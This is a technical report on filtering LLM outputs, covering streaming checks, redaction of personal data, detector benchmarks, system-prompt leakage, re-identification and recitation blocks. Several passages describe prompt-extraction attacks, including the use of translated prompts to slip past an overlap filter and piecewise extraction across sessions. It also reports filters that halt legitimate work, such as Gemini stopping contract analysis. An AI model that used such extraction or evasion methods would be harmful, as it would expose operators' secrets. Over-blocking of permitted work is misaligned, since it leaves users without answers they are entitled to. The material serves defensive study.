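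|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the full answer | 20.5 seconds | Only what the system chose to deliver | Use any disposition |
| Check in chunks | 2.5 seconds | Earlier chunks that looked harmless by themselves | Mask or drop the current chunk, or stop |
| Stream alongside the check | No added wait | Faulty text, until the filter catches up | Stop, and try to remove what is on the screen |

Holding the full answer until it has been checked leaves all five actions available, because the user hasn't seen anything. Google's integration of Model Armor with Gemini works only this way, according to Promptfoo. The delay grows with the length of the answer, so this method suits short replies and programs that need the whole answer before they can use it.

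Checking in chunks is the default for streamed answers on Amazon's and Microsoft's services. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this synchronous mode. Developers can also build this themselves, and AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) describes a version that masks text before the user sees it. To reduce the delay, AWS suggests running several filters on several chunks in parallel, though its sample code doesn't do so.

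A filter that checks each chunk separately can miss a fault spread across several. One chunk may contain a patient's name and the next a diagnosis, and neither is a leak without the other. A filter that checks the earlier text along with each new chunk can detect the combination in time to withhold the diagnosis, but it has already released the name and can no longer refuse the whole answer.

In Amazon's asynchronous mode, the service sends each chunk as soon as the model has written it and scans it in the background. When the filter finds a fault, it blocks the chunks that follow. AWS states that this mode doesn't support masking of sensitive information. An operator who chooses it for the fastest streaming therefore can't use the filter to redact answers, for example by replacing email addresses with a label.

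Azure has a similar mode, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* says the filter flags faulty text within about 1,000 characters. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and they are sent one word at a time. The filter then reports that a passage of nearly 1,000 characters contains no hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. Its next message flags the same passage as protected text and ends the stream, but by then the user could have read all of it.

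A thousand characters is around 170 words of English. That is much longer than a password, a home address or a diagnosis, so a filter running alongside the stream offers almost no protection against leaks. It protects better against harm that takes pages to deliver, such as a long technical procedure, because it can cut the answer off before the useful part is complete. Microsoft recommends this mode for internal tools and creative writing, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

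A system can also hold back only the risky part of a stream. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, an add-on for the Drupal website software, lets text through immediately until it meets a marker that opens a sensitive passage. It holds everything up to the closing marker, replaces it with a safe message and then resumes. This allows redaction with almost no delay, but only if the markers are in the right places. It works for text with a known position, such as a model's reasoning before its answer, but would miss a phone number that the model mentions in passing.

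### Stopping partway and taking text back

When a filter stops a stream, the application has to handle a partial answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers that can end a response while Claude is writing it. *Handle streaming refusals*, from Anthropic, explains that the response still arrives with a success code and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A company that monitors only its error rate will miss these stops. It will also miss refusals when developers submit requests in bulk, because the results count a refused request as a success.

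After a stop, the developer must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the history. Otherwise, Claude will refuse later requests in the conversation too. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole conversation. A user can therefore lose much more than one answer to a false positive, although the developer can also retry the request on another Claude model.

In most cases the application should remove the fragment and tell the user that the answer was incomplete, because half an answer can be more dangerous than none. Instructions for relighting a boiler, for example, might break off just before the step about checking for gas, and a program that receives half a file of code may run it. Stopping late also costs money, since Microsoft and AWS both charge for text the model wrote before the filter blocked it.

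The application has to remove text that is already on the screen. Microsoft tells developers who use Azure's asynchronous mode to build in this step, and to use the default mode if they can't. The service returns character positions with its findings, so the application can work out roughly which text to delete.

Deletion helps if the user hasn't read that far, and it keeps the passage out of a saved conversation. It doesn't remove copies or screenshots, and it comes too late if another program has already used the text. It can also draw attention to the passage, because a vanishing paragraph is noticeable. Microsoft's contracts treat late detection as weaker protection. Text flagged as protected after delivery may not qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which the company defends customers against copyright claims.

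### Agents act before they answer

An agent may call several tools before it writes anything for the user. For example, a shop's agent might issue a refund nobody is owed and then write, "I've refunded your order." A filter on the final text can block that sentence, but the refund has already gone through. Blocking may make things worse, because the customer and the shop lose the one message that reported the mistake.

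The check therefore belongs right next to the tool, as OpenAI recommends. Microsoft lets operators of agents on its Foundry platform place checks at four points: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview and run only if the operator sets them up. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence filter only on its input and output, so the filter never scans what the agent sends to its tools or what they return.

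An agent's guardrail also replaces the one on its underlying model, so any check that only the model's guardrail includes doesn't run for the agent. Operators can't use the annotate-only setting with agents either, so they can't test a new filter on an agent's live traffic without letting it block. They can still test the filter on records of past sessions.

The usual argument for streaming doesn't apply to tool calls, because nobody reads a call as the model writes it and the tool can't start until the request is complete. Holding the request for half a second adds little to a task that may take minutes, and it lets the system refuse the call, correct it or ask a person. An operator can be less strict about actions that are easy to undo. Saving a draft email can pass with a log entry, but sending it should wait for the check.

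Stopping an agent partway raises a further problem, because some of its actions may already have taken effect. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refusal ends the turn and the session goes idle. One of the fields that give the reason for stopping can read "end_turn" even after a refusal, so Anthropic tells developers to check a second field as well. A program that reads only the first could treat the task as finished. If the agent had cancelled a customer's old order but not yet placed the new one, the customer would be left without an order.

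## Redact: removing part of an answer

Redaction fits when only a few words of an answer are at fault and the rest is useful and something the reader is allowed to see. Suppose a shop's AI assistant explains how to return a parcel but includes another customer's phone number. Removing the number protects that customer and leaves the instructions usable. Redaction helps little if the answer contains almost nothing besides the number, or if the remaining details still identify the other customer.

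A redacting filter finds the *spans*, or stretches of text, that may be sensitive. It then decides which of them this reader is not allowed to see, replaces those and checks the result.

### Finding the spans

Email addresses, access keys and card numbers have a fixed format, so a filter can find them with a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes a string of characters. A pattern can also use the surrounding text without removing it. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recognize an American postal code by the state in front of it, and remove only the number from "TN 38103". Their pattern for dates of birth matches a date only after words such as "DOB", so it doesn't remove employment dates.

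A checksum rules out many strings that merely look like card numbers. Card issuers choose the last digit of a card number so that the whole number passes the Luhn check. Counting from the right, the filter doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. For the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 the total is 30, so it passes. About one random number in ten also passes, so the filter can still mistake a long order number for a card number.

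Names have no fixed format, so a filter needs a model trained to recognize them from context. Yashwant and colleagues, who work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, tested this on 100 short synthetic résumés containing 900 pieces of personal data. Pattern matching, plus a rule that removed the résumé owner's name wherever it appeared, caught 800 but missed all 100 referees' names because nobody had given the system those names. Three designs with a name recognizer caught all 900, and two of them used Presidio, an open-source redaction tool from Microsoft.

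The fastest of the three took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, against 0.2 for patterns alone. A typical model call in the same study took nine seconds, so speed is a poor reason to rely on patterns. But the recognizer mistook "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name, and the team had to add a list of words to ignore.

Detectors depend heavily on context. Privacy Filter, a small open model, labels each word or part of a word with one of eight categories, such as private phone number or secret, or with none. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the model found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% when the number stood alone. A filter that checks a streamed answer in small chunks may therefore miss a number because the identifying phrase was in the previous chunk. Privacy Filter found only 41%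 of addresses, even when an identifying phrase came first.

Users can make detection harder by asking the model for an unusual format. Privacy Filter's recall (the share of personal data it found) was 67% when digits were spelled out as words and 63% when extra spaces broke up the text.

### Deciding what the reader may see

A detector can find a phone number without determining whether the reader is entitled to see it. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents by hand, separating items that are always sensitive from items whose sensitivity depends on context. They asked 85 people to redact extracts. On average, people redacted 89% of the always-sensitive items and left 94% of the harmless text alone, but they redacted only 48% of the context-dependent items. Some people removed nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly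 any. An operator therefore has to write down its redaction rule rather than rely on common sense.

The hardest case is personal data that belongs to the user. A customer types in her new address and asks the assistant for a letter telling her bank that she has moved. A filter that masks every address returns a letter saying "I have moved to {ADDRESS}". The letter is useless without the address, and masking it protects nobody. The same problem arises when a nurse asks for a patient's date of birth that she is entitled to see and the filter masks it.

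The application can avoid most of these mistakes by giving the filter a list of values the user typed in the conversation and a list of values from records the user has permission to open. The filter lets through anything on either list and masks the rest. Mend, a software-security vendor, offers a simpler version in its library, where a developer can list exact strings for the filter to ignore.

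The lists need to be narrow. If a user types a stranger's name, the filter can let the name through, but it shouldn't release that person's address. The first list should also leave out web pages and emails that the model read during the conversation, because their contents may belong to somebody else.

### Replacing the text

Suppose a letting agency's assistant summarizes a repair for a contractor who isn't allowed to see the tenants' personal details. The draft reads: "Maria Lopez reported the leak. Ana Costa let the plumber in, and Maria Lopez paid him. Call Ana Costa on 020 7946 0018."

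| Replacement | What the contractor reads |
|---|---|
| Deletion | reported the leak. let the plumber in, and paid him. Call on. |
| Fixed mask | [REDACTED] reported the leak. [REDACTED] let the plumber in, and [REDACTED] paid him. Call [REDACTED] on [REDACTED]. |
| Typed label | [NAME] reported the leak. [NAME] let the plumber in, and [NAME] paid him. Call [NAME] on [PHONE]. |
| Consistent pseudonym | Person A reported the leak. Person B let the plumber in, and Person A paid him. Call Person B on Phone A. |
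| Reversible token | N-7F3 reported the leak. N-C21 let the plumber in, and N-7F3 paid him. Call N-C21 on P-90E. |

With the typed labels, the contractor can tell that names were removed but not whether they belonged to one tenant or three. The pseudonyms show that the person who reported the leak also paid the plumber. But they also make it easier to build a profile of someone, especially if the system calls Maria Lopez "Person A" in every answer. Restarting the letters in each answer prevents that.

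A reversible token works like a pseudonym, but the system keeps a table for restoring the original. The agency could send the tokens to the contractor and restore the names for its own manager. The table contains personal data, so it needs protecting too. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, use reversible tokens in prompts sent to an outside model. They hold the table in memory for one request and discard it after restoring the values in the reply. If the program crashes before then, nobody can restore the values, but the researchers prefer that to keeping a copy on disk.

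*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these replacements reduce usefulness by having models answer test questions with names, places and similar details replaced. On multi-step reasoning problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with consistent pseudonyms, 0.58 with typed labels and 0.52 with a fixed mask. It scored 0.70 or 0.73 on the original text (the paper gives both). Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because the researchers could turn pseudonyms back into names before marking the answers, but not labels or masks.

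Pseudonyms didn't help much when the task depended on the actual names. On questions about retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Averaged over eleven sets of questions, the five models lost between 2.3 and 6.9 percentage points.

The study tested models from 2024 on redacted questions, so it is only indirect evidence about people who read redacted answers. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a tool for redacting confidential documents, reports that its redacted text can stay useful for a variety of tasks. Both findings could be right, since the loss depends on whether the task needs the missing details. For example, if someone asks who runs a company, replacing the name with "Person A" removes the whole answer.

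### Checking the result

After replacing the spans, the filter should search the answer for every value it removed, including shorter forms, because "Maria Lopez" may still appear as "Lopez" in a file name or link. This search can't find items the detector missed. For uncertain detections, LLM-Redactor has a strict mode that refuses the whole request if the detector's confidence in any item is below 0.5.

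The filter also needs to check the format again after redacting. Nakrani proposes a chain of checks in which the format check comes first and the leak check fourth, so a mask can break the format of an answer that has already passed the format check. If a record contains the line `"account": 48291037` and the filter replaces the number with `{ACCOUNT}`, the record is no longer valid JSON. Putting the label in quotation marks fixes the syntax, but a program that expects a number will still reject it.

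Redacted text can also leak through the technical record that Amazon's filter returns with each result. AWS states that this record contains the original value so that the application can use it. If the application forwards the whole record to the user's browser, it also sends any phone number that the filter masked.

### Missing one item

A redacted document is clean only if the detector finds every sensitive item in it. If a detector finds 97% of items and its errors are independent, the chance that it finds all the items in a document with 20 of them is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. To fully clean 95% of such documents, it would have to find about 99.7% of items.

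Real errors tend to cluster. A detector that fails on an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears, so one document leaks the name ten times while others leak nothing. With the same 97% average, clustering would raise the share of documents that leak nothing above 54%, and to as much as 97% if the detector found either everything in a document or nothing.

The residual harm, r, depends on what the items are. If each of 20 email addresses does a little harm, missing 3% of them leaves 3% of the harm. If the items are 20 passwords and any one of them opens the whole system, the expected remaining harm is 46%. A partial disposition is worth using only when r + u is below 1, so redaction would then have to preserve more than 46% of the answer's value.

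### Results on recent benchmarks

Benchmarks of personal-data removal mostly report *precision*, the share of flagged text that was sensitive, and *recall*, the share of sensitive text that the detector flagged. The table gives OpenAI's results for Privacy Filter on three datasets, counted by word or part of a word.

| Dataset | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | Synthetic text in several languages | 94.0% | 98.0% |
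| CredData | Program code containing passwords and keys | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| SPY | Synthetic legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| SPY, after extra training on 10% of its training data | The same | 96.3% | 96.0% |

Precision on SPY is low partly because the dataset labels only details about the person asking, so flagging a doctor's name counts as a false positive. A little training on that rule removed most of the errors, which is a good reason for operators to test and tune a detector on their own answers.

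OpenAI also corrected labels in PII-Masking-300k that it judged wrong, which raised precision to 96.8%. It removed apparent false positives after a model reviewed them, but made no similar correction for items Privacy Filter seemed to have missed, so the uncorrected figure is safer to use.

Detectors score much lower on more varied text. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64, GPT-4.1 0.60, Privacy Filter 0.51, an open model called GLiNER 0.32 and Presidio 0.20. Privacy Filter had scored 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k.

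For the most sensitive data, such as religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 77% and Presidio 7%. Presidio's design had caught everything in the résumé study, with the help of extra patterns and the rule for the owner's name. At 77% recall, even a record with three such items would come out fully redacted less than half the time. These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because a detector scored only if it named the right type of data, and a filter that masked someone's religion under the wrong label would still have hidden it.

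How much redaction misses depends as much on the type of text as on the type of data. Agyemang and colleagues combined pattern matching with a name recognizer and found that 15% of sensitive items in ordinary prose survived at least in part, compared with 32% in configuration files and 59% in proprietary code.

RedactionBench scores 35 models on whether they remove the text that must be redacted and leave harmless text intact. The best group, large models that edited the document with software tools, averaged 0.71 out of 1. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, the same group scored 0.81 and the majority decisions of the human volunteers scored 0.77, so human review doesn't guarantee correct redaction either. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) still advise close human oversight in fields such as healthcare and law, because leading models struggle to redact perfectly while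 keeping a text useful.

None of these datasets contains answers from a working chatbot. A chatbot's tidy prose may be easier to screen than a scanned form, but an operator would have to measure that.

### What redaction breaks

Redaction also damages answers that were fine. In OpenAI's demonstration of Privacy Filter, an email confirms the date of a product launch. The filter labels the launch date a private date and masks it, so the reader can't tell when the launch is.

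Redaction breaks code especially easily. Amazon's filter looks for personal data in variable names as well as in text, and a program stops working if the filter masks a variable's name in one place but not another. OpenAI warns that its filter may also mask harmless strings that resemble secrets, such as sample keys and hashes (strings computed from data, often to check that a file is intact). On CredData, about a quarter of what OpenAI's filter flagged was not a secret.

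Masked numbers can lead to wrong conclusions. Deußer and colleagues describe a question in which the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40. When placeholders replaced both amounts, a model concluded that the euro had fallen. A person is more likely to notice the missing amounts than a program that uses the answer for its next step.

Names of public figures often need no protection. AWS defines its name type as an individual's name and lists no exception for famous people, so a Bedrock filter set to mask names could change "Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" to "{NAME} wrote *Pride and Prejudice*". OpenAI's Privacy Filter is meant to mask only private people, but OpenAI says it sometimes masks public ones. The same problem is more serious with phone numbers, because a filter that masks all of them also removes crisis line numbers.

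The worst errors leave no visible gap. If a filter deletes the name from "Don't pay Mr Hale in cash", the tenant reads "Don't pay in cash", which is a different instruction. Realistic substitutes can also mislead. In one medical question, the software used by Deußer and colleagues replaced "his wife" with the invented name Azalea Kahler, so readers could no longer tell how the two people were related. Visible labels avoid most of these errors, and a short note that the system removed personal data explains the labels.

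### Masking one type and blocking another

Amazon's filter lets a customer choose whether to block, mask or only detect each type of personal data, with separate choices for prompts and responses. AWS suggests blocking for an assistant that answers general questions from public documents, where personal data shouldn't appear. It suggests masking for summaries of customer-service calls, which are full of names but still useful without them. Prowler, a security tool that checks AWS settings, recommends blocking high-risk disclosures and masking where the reader needs the context.

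LangChain's *PIIMiddleware*, part of a toolkit for building agents, allows the same kind of choice. Its sample code masks all but the last few digits of card numbers, replaces web addresses with a label, and blocks any text that contains an access key.

Redaction succeeds only if the detector finds every item, whereas a block succeeds if it finds any one of them. Suppose an answer contains two access keys and the detector finds each with a probability of 97%. Redaction leaves at least one key in the answer about 6% of the time. A block lets the answer out only if the detector misses both keys, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The added safety is worth losing the answer when a single key could give access to a company's systems, but seldom when the items are first names.

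Whether a partial mask is suitable also depends on the data. Leaving the last four digits of a card number visible lets a customer with two cards tell them apart, but the same mask would reveal an entire four-digit PIN. A second filter can also remove what the first one left visible. Amazon's filter recognizes a card number even when only the last four digits are present, so an operator who runs it after LangChain's mask may lose the digits that the mask was meant to keep.

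Customers also need to check whether a setting covers prompts, responses or both. By default, LangChain's filter checks what users type but not what the model writes. Mend's library can mask personal data in prompts but can only block it in responses, so a developer who wants to remove one phone number from an answer needs a different tool.

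## Leaks that redaction cannot fix

Redaction can remove a stray phone number, but some leaks can't be cut out of an answer. A model can paraphrase an entire confidential document, or describe someone so exactly that a reader doesn't need the name. Redaction also fails when a password is sent before the filter has checked it. Nakrani's sample code refuses an answer with an "unredactable" leak, but the chapter doesn't explain how to recognize one.

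### A test for redactability

The following test was drawn up for this report. A leak is redactable only if the filter can remove some set of spans so that:

- the reader can't recover the secret from the text that remains;
- the remaining text is still worth having;
- the gap itself reveals nothing about the secret.

A secret here is any information this reader isn't entitled to have, such as a password or a stranger's diagnosis. The same set of spans has to meet all three conditions, and cutting more text to hide the secret usually makes the rest less useful. The filter also has to account for what the reader could learn by combining the remaining text with a web search or the assistant's earlier answers.

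American freedom-of-information law applies a similar test to government records. The Department of Justice's *The "Reasonable Segregation" Obligation* (1993) explains that an agency that withholds part of a record must still release any "reasonably segregable portion" of it. Under a rule quoted in a later Department of Justice notice, the agency must also indicate how much it deleted, unless doing so would harm the interest that the deletion protects. Sometimes nothing useful is left to release, as in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Property of the People, Inc. et al v. Department of Justice* (2022), where the judge read 50 sample documents from two FBI files and found no meaningful information that the agency could separate and release.

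In the cost rule, r is high when the reader can still work out the secret, and u is high when the remaining text is useless. A leak can have r + u below 1 and still not be redactable. For example, a mask that leaves half of the harm and destroys a tenth of the value gives r + u = 0.6, but half of the harm from a leaked master password is still far too much.

The cost rule also needs an adjustment, because it treats a harmful answer as worthless. An answer that leaks a password may also contain good instructions. Suppose the filter is certain of the leak and the rest of the answer is worth B. Redacting then costs rH + uB and refusing costs B, so redacting is better than refusing only when

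r < (1−u)B/H.

If u is 0.1 and B is 1, redaction may leave up to 9% of the harm when H is 10, but only 0.09% when H is 1,000.

### Secrets spread through the text

Suppose a furniture shop's assistant has hidden instructions to open at £900 for a sofa, drop to £800 if the customer hesitates twice, and never go below £760. A customer asks it for a short story about a sofa seller. The assistant writes about a merchant who asks for nine hundred, takes off a hundred at the customer's second sigh, and turns away anyone who offers less than seven hundred and sixty.

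The story repeats none of the instructions word for word. If the filter masks only the amounts, the customer still learns to hesitate twice. Masking everything the customer could use would remove the whole story.

Hidden instructions like these are called a *system prompt*, and attackers often extract them. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 publicly accessible applications on six commercial platforms and found that 1,064 leaked their prompts. They couldn't see the real prompts, so they asked developers to confirm leaks where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if similar content appeared in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers agreed.

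About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. Every leaked prompt exposed how the application worked, and 1.6% of them contained access keys or similar credentials. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key for a mapping service. Such a key belongs in the code that calls the service, outside the model's input.

A simple output filter blocks any answer that shares five consecutive words with the system prompt. In one comparison in *PSM* (2025), this filter cut the leakage rate from 59% to 3% on a standard set of attacks, but only from 59% to 48% on attacks that used other languages. A translated prompt gives away just as much as the original but shares no five-word sequence with it.

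An operator can refuse the whole answer, as Anthropic does when it blocks attempts to extract its models' reasoning. But an attacker may infer from a refusal that the draft came close to something secret.

### Answering again without the secret

The system can instead discard the flagged answer and have the model answer the same request without the secret in its context. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) does this for system prompts.

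Their detector uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each word or part of a word as it writes. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer. The operator collects two sets of these averages beforehand, one from answers written with the system prompt and one from answers written without it. The detector compares how well the new answer's average fits each set, and passes the answer only if the average fits the set without the prompt well enough. The operator sets the cut-off by choosing what share of leaking answers the test may miss, which the researchers usually set at 5%.

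When the detector flags an answer, the model writes a new one under a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions. For streamed answers, the system can stop the model at the first sign of a leak and have it continue from there under the dummy prompt. The user sees no apology or break in the answer.

The researchers measured how closely an attacker's text resembled the real prompt, on a scale from −100 to 100. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, attacks scored 91.0 without a defence and 73.1 with PromptKeeper. Attacks on a model that had never received the prompt scored 73.2, so the defence removed nearly all of the measurable leakage. It removed a smaller share when the attacker reconstructed the prompt from answers to ordinary questions such as "How can you help me?". Those attacks scored 90.9 without a defence, 85.0 with PromptKeeper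 and 83.0 against a model without the prompt.

Yang and colleagues got worse results when they tested PromptKeeper with 50 prompts like those real applications use, 200 attacks for each model and about 5,000 ordinary requests. They compared it with four defences that only change the wording of the system prompt. A model graded leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10.

| Model | Leakage, PromptKeeper | Leakage, wording defences | Usefulness, PromptKeeper | Usefulness, wording defences |
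|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.58 | 5.37–6.08 | 3.99 | 7.11–7.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.85 | 5.63–7.09 | 5.57 | 7.13–7.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.53 | 5.25–6.39 | 4.45 | 6.00–7.09 |

PromptKeeper more than halved leakage on two of the models but did little on Llama 3.1, and it made answers less useful on all three. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in usefulness to false positives, because ordinary answers to open-ended requests vary more than the detector assumes. The detector may also fail to distinguish an answer that reveals the system prompt from one that merely follows it, because the examples of leaking answers it learns from are ordinary answers written under that prompt.

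Both teams tested small models. The detector also needs the probability of every word in the answer, which many commercial services don't supply. Yang and colleagues propose a defence that works earlier. They train an addition to the prompt that keeps the model's attention on the instruction not to disclose. They report about the same protection as the strongest existing defences, with answers over 33% more useful on average, but nobody else has yet confirmed this.

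Neither approach deals with a secret that leaks in pieces. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) observes that most defences check individual requests, individual answers or the prompt itself, and few watch for coordinated extraction. If the sofa assistant reveals its opening price on Monday and its lowest price on Tuesday, each answer may look harmless by itself.

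### People identifiable without their names

Suppose an education office's assistant summarizes staff absences for a budget planner. The draft says Helen Marsh, head teacher of the primary school in Aldbeck, has been away since March with multiple sclerosis. The filter masks her name, but Aldbeck has only one primary school, and its website names the head teacher.

The filter has to keep the answer from linking the person to the illness, and how it can do that depends on what the planner asked. If the planner asked what temporary staff will cost, the answer can leave out both the town and the illness. If the planner asked which schools need a temporary head, the answer has to name Aldbeck but can leave out the illness. If the planner asked why the head of Aldbeck is away, redaction cannot protect her and still leave an answer to the question.

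Medical researchers have long known that combinations of details can identify people. According to *DIRI* (2024), sex, date of birth and postal code together identify 87% of people in the United States. DIRI uses language models to match redacted clinical notes to patients. It still identified 9% of the patients in a database of several thousand after existing tools had masked every identifier they could find.

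A patient's diagnosis can be both private information and a detail that helps identify them. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives the example of a child with cancer, who can be identified by the combination of a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date. A doctor reading the clinical note for research may need all three. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which presents a tool for removing identifiers from clinical notes, warns that redacting everything a detector finds also removes clinical content. Physicians reviewed the detector's false positives and found that most of these redactions had changed the meaning of the note.

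Web search makes it much easier to match such details to a name. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) built 822 synthetic interviews around facts about real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. They removed people's names and told models with a search tool to identify each interviewee. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

An attacker can also tell which answers to trust. In six of the set-ups, the names the model gave with high confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time.

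Wen and Li then tried several ways of protecting 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve attackers had succeeded.

| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average rate of correct identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask named entities with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
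| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio's masking, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Most of the phrases that identified people were ordinary, such as a role combined with a project and a time period. If identification is the harm, masking leaves r at about 0.83 (62.0 divided by 75.1), so it is worth using only if it destroys less than 17% of the answer's value. Removing the passages that the trained model marked lowers r to about 0.47 but damages the text more.

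False details gave slightly better protection on average, but they are a poor choice for an output filter because they make the answer untrue. They can also lead an attacker to accuse the wrong person. Several of the models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

These rates don't apply to the general population, because the interviewees had all published details about themselves and the 143 interviews came from those that attackers had already solved. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks, but had no list of true identities to confirm the matches. They cite two earlier studies of the same collection that concentrated on scientists, whose publications are easy to search. One identified 6 of 24 interviewees and the other 9 of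 33.

The interviews also contain about 800 words from each person, much more than a typical chatbot answer includes about anyone. An assistant that summarizes a personnel file or a long email chain is closer to the tested case.

In another experiment, Wen and Li instructed the attacking models to protect privacy, and the models withheld the name in 989 of 1,716 answers. Of those 989 answers, 58% still described the person in detail. One gave the person's research field, two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship. A filter that looks only for names would pass that answer, even though a reader could find the name by searching for those details.

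A filter could have a second model try to identify the person from the redacted text, and refuse the answer if it succeeds. Failure would be weaker evidence than success, because another model with better search results might succeed next year. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review of the medical research, concludes that the remaining risk is hard to quantify. It also considers the protections around the text, such as the secure environments in which British researchers read health data. A chatbot that answers the public has no such protection.

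### When the mask gives the answer

Suppose a clinic's booking assistant can read patient records, and a caller asks whether a patient has HIV. If the patient doesn't, the assistant replies, "No, the record shows no such diagnosis." If the patient does, the filter masks the name of the condition, which the caller already gave in the question, and the caller reads, "Yes, the record shows a diagnosis of [CONDITION]."

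Masking the whole sentence doesn't prevent a leak if the filter masks mainly positive answers. Suppose 1 in 200 patients has HIV, and the filter masks 95% of positive replies and 2% of negative ones. Among 20,000 patients, it masks 95 positive replies and 398 negative ones. A caller who sees a mask can therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the patient has HIV from 0.5% to about 19%. A more accurate filter makes the mask more informative. If it masked only 0.1% of negative replies, the estimate would rise to about 83%.

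A filter's visible reaction, such as a mask, a refusal or an error message, can disclose information. The remedy is to give the same neutral reply whether or not the draft contained the secret. The assistant could tell every caller, "I can't discuss any patient's diagnoses. Clinic staff can help if you have permission to see the record." It should choose this reply based on the question and the caller's permissions before it opens the record, so that nothing in the record can affect the reply.

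American law similarly allows an agency to neither confirm nor deny that it has a record when admitting the record exists would itself reveal protected information. This protects a person under investigation only if the agency gives the same reply about people it has never investigated. If it normally said "we have no file" about those people, declining to say so about someone else would suggest that it had a file on them.

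A uniform reply withholds many answers to protect a few, but the loss is small if the system checks permissions properly. A caller with no right to know that one patient has HIV also has no right to know that another doesn't. The loss is larger when a filter gives the reply to all questions on a broad subject. If the clinic's assistant gave it to every question containing "HIV", someone asking where to get a test would not get an answer.

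### Memorized text and code

When a model reproduces text from its training data, such as a poem, a news article or a program, the problem is usually a breach of copyright or of a software licence. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that compresses images, and 90% of the answer matches code whose licence requires attribution. Deleting the matching part would leave a few lines that don't run.

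According to GitHub, users of its coding assistant, Copilot, can block suggestions that match public code, or allow them and receive a notice of the source and any licence that GitHub detects. Copilot compares the suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of public repositories on GitHub, which doesn't cover code published elsewhere. GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

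Blocking does little harm when the assistant is suggesting the next few lines, because the programmer can type them. The notice is more useful for longer answers, but only if the programmer sees it. Copilot's chat shows a notice of similar code with the response and links to the details. For suggestions inside a file, the programmer has to open a log, and the entry appears only after they accept the code. In GitHub's sample log, one short function matches two repositories, one with a strict open-source licence and one with no licence that GitHub could find, so the programmer still has to decide whether to use the code.

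Google's Gemini models can stop writing and give RECITATION as the reason. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says this means the output may resemble certain data. It advises developers to make the prompt as distinctive as possible and raise the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random.

That advice may help when the model starts reproducing a familiar passage by accident, but it is much less suitable for an assistant that has to quote accurately. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, the developer of a legal assistant reports that Gemini repeatedly stops partway through analysing contracts, leases and police reports that users have uploaded. The users see half an answer and a generic error. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, another developer describes the same problem with their own files and says it happens every time they repeat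 the prompt. These two complaints don't show how common the problem is.

Making the wording more random works badly for a lease summary, because changing one word can change who pays for the roof. A better filter would exempt passages that appear in the uploaded file, much as a redacting filter can let through an address that the user typed. The exemption would need a limit, because a user can upload a pirated novel and ask for it back one chapter at a time.

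### Secrets already delivered

Suppose a company's assistant streams a configuration file to a contractor while the filter checks it in parallel. The filter flags a database password in the file a few seconds after it appears on the screen, too late for redaction or any other disposition to undo the disclosure.

The operator then has to treat the leak as a security incident. It should change the password, check whether anyone has used the old one, remove the text from saved conversations and notify whoever is responsible for the database. Changing the password comes first because it is the only step that stops further access. Similarly, when Google knows that a key to its Gemini service has leaked, it blocks the key and tells the owner to create a new one.

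A diagnosis or a home address can't be changed as easily as a key. Once one has leaked, the most useful step is to notify the person, since someone whose address has reached a violent former partner may need to move. An operator should therefore accept more delay and more false positives to block such facts than to block a key it can replace in a minute.

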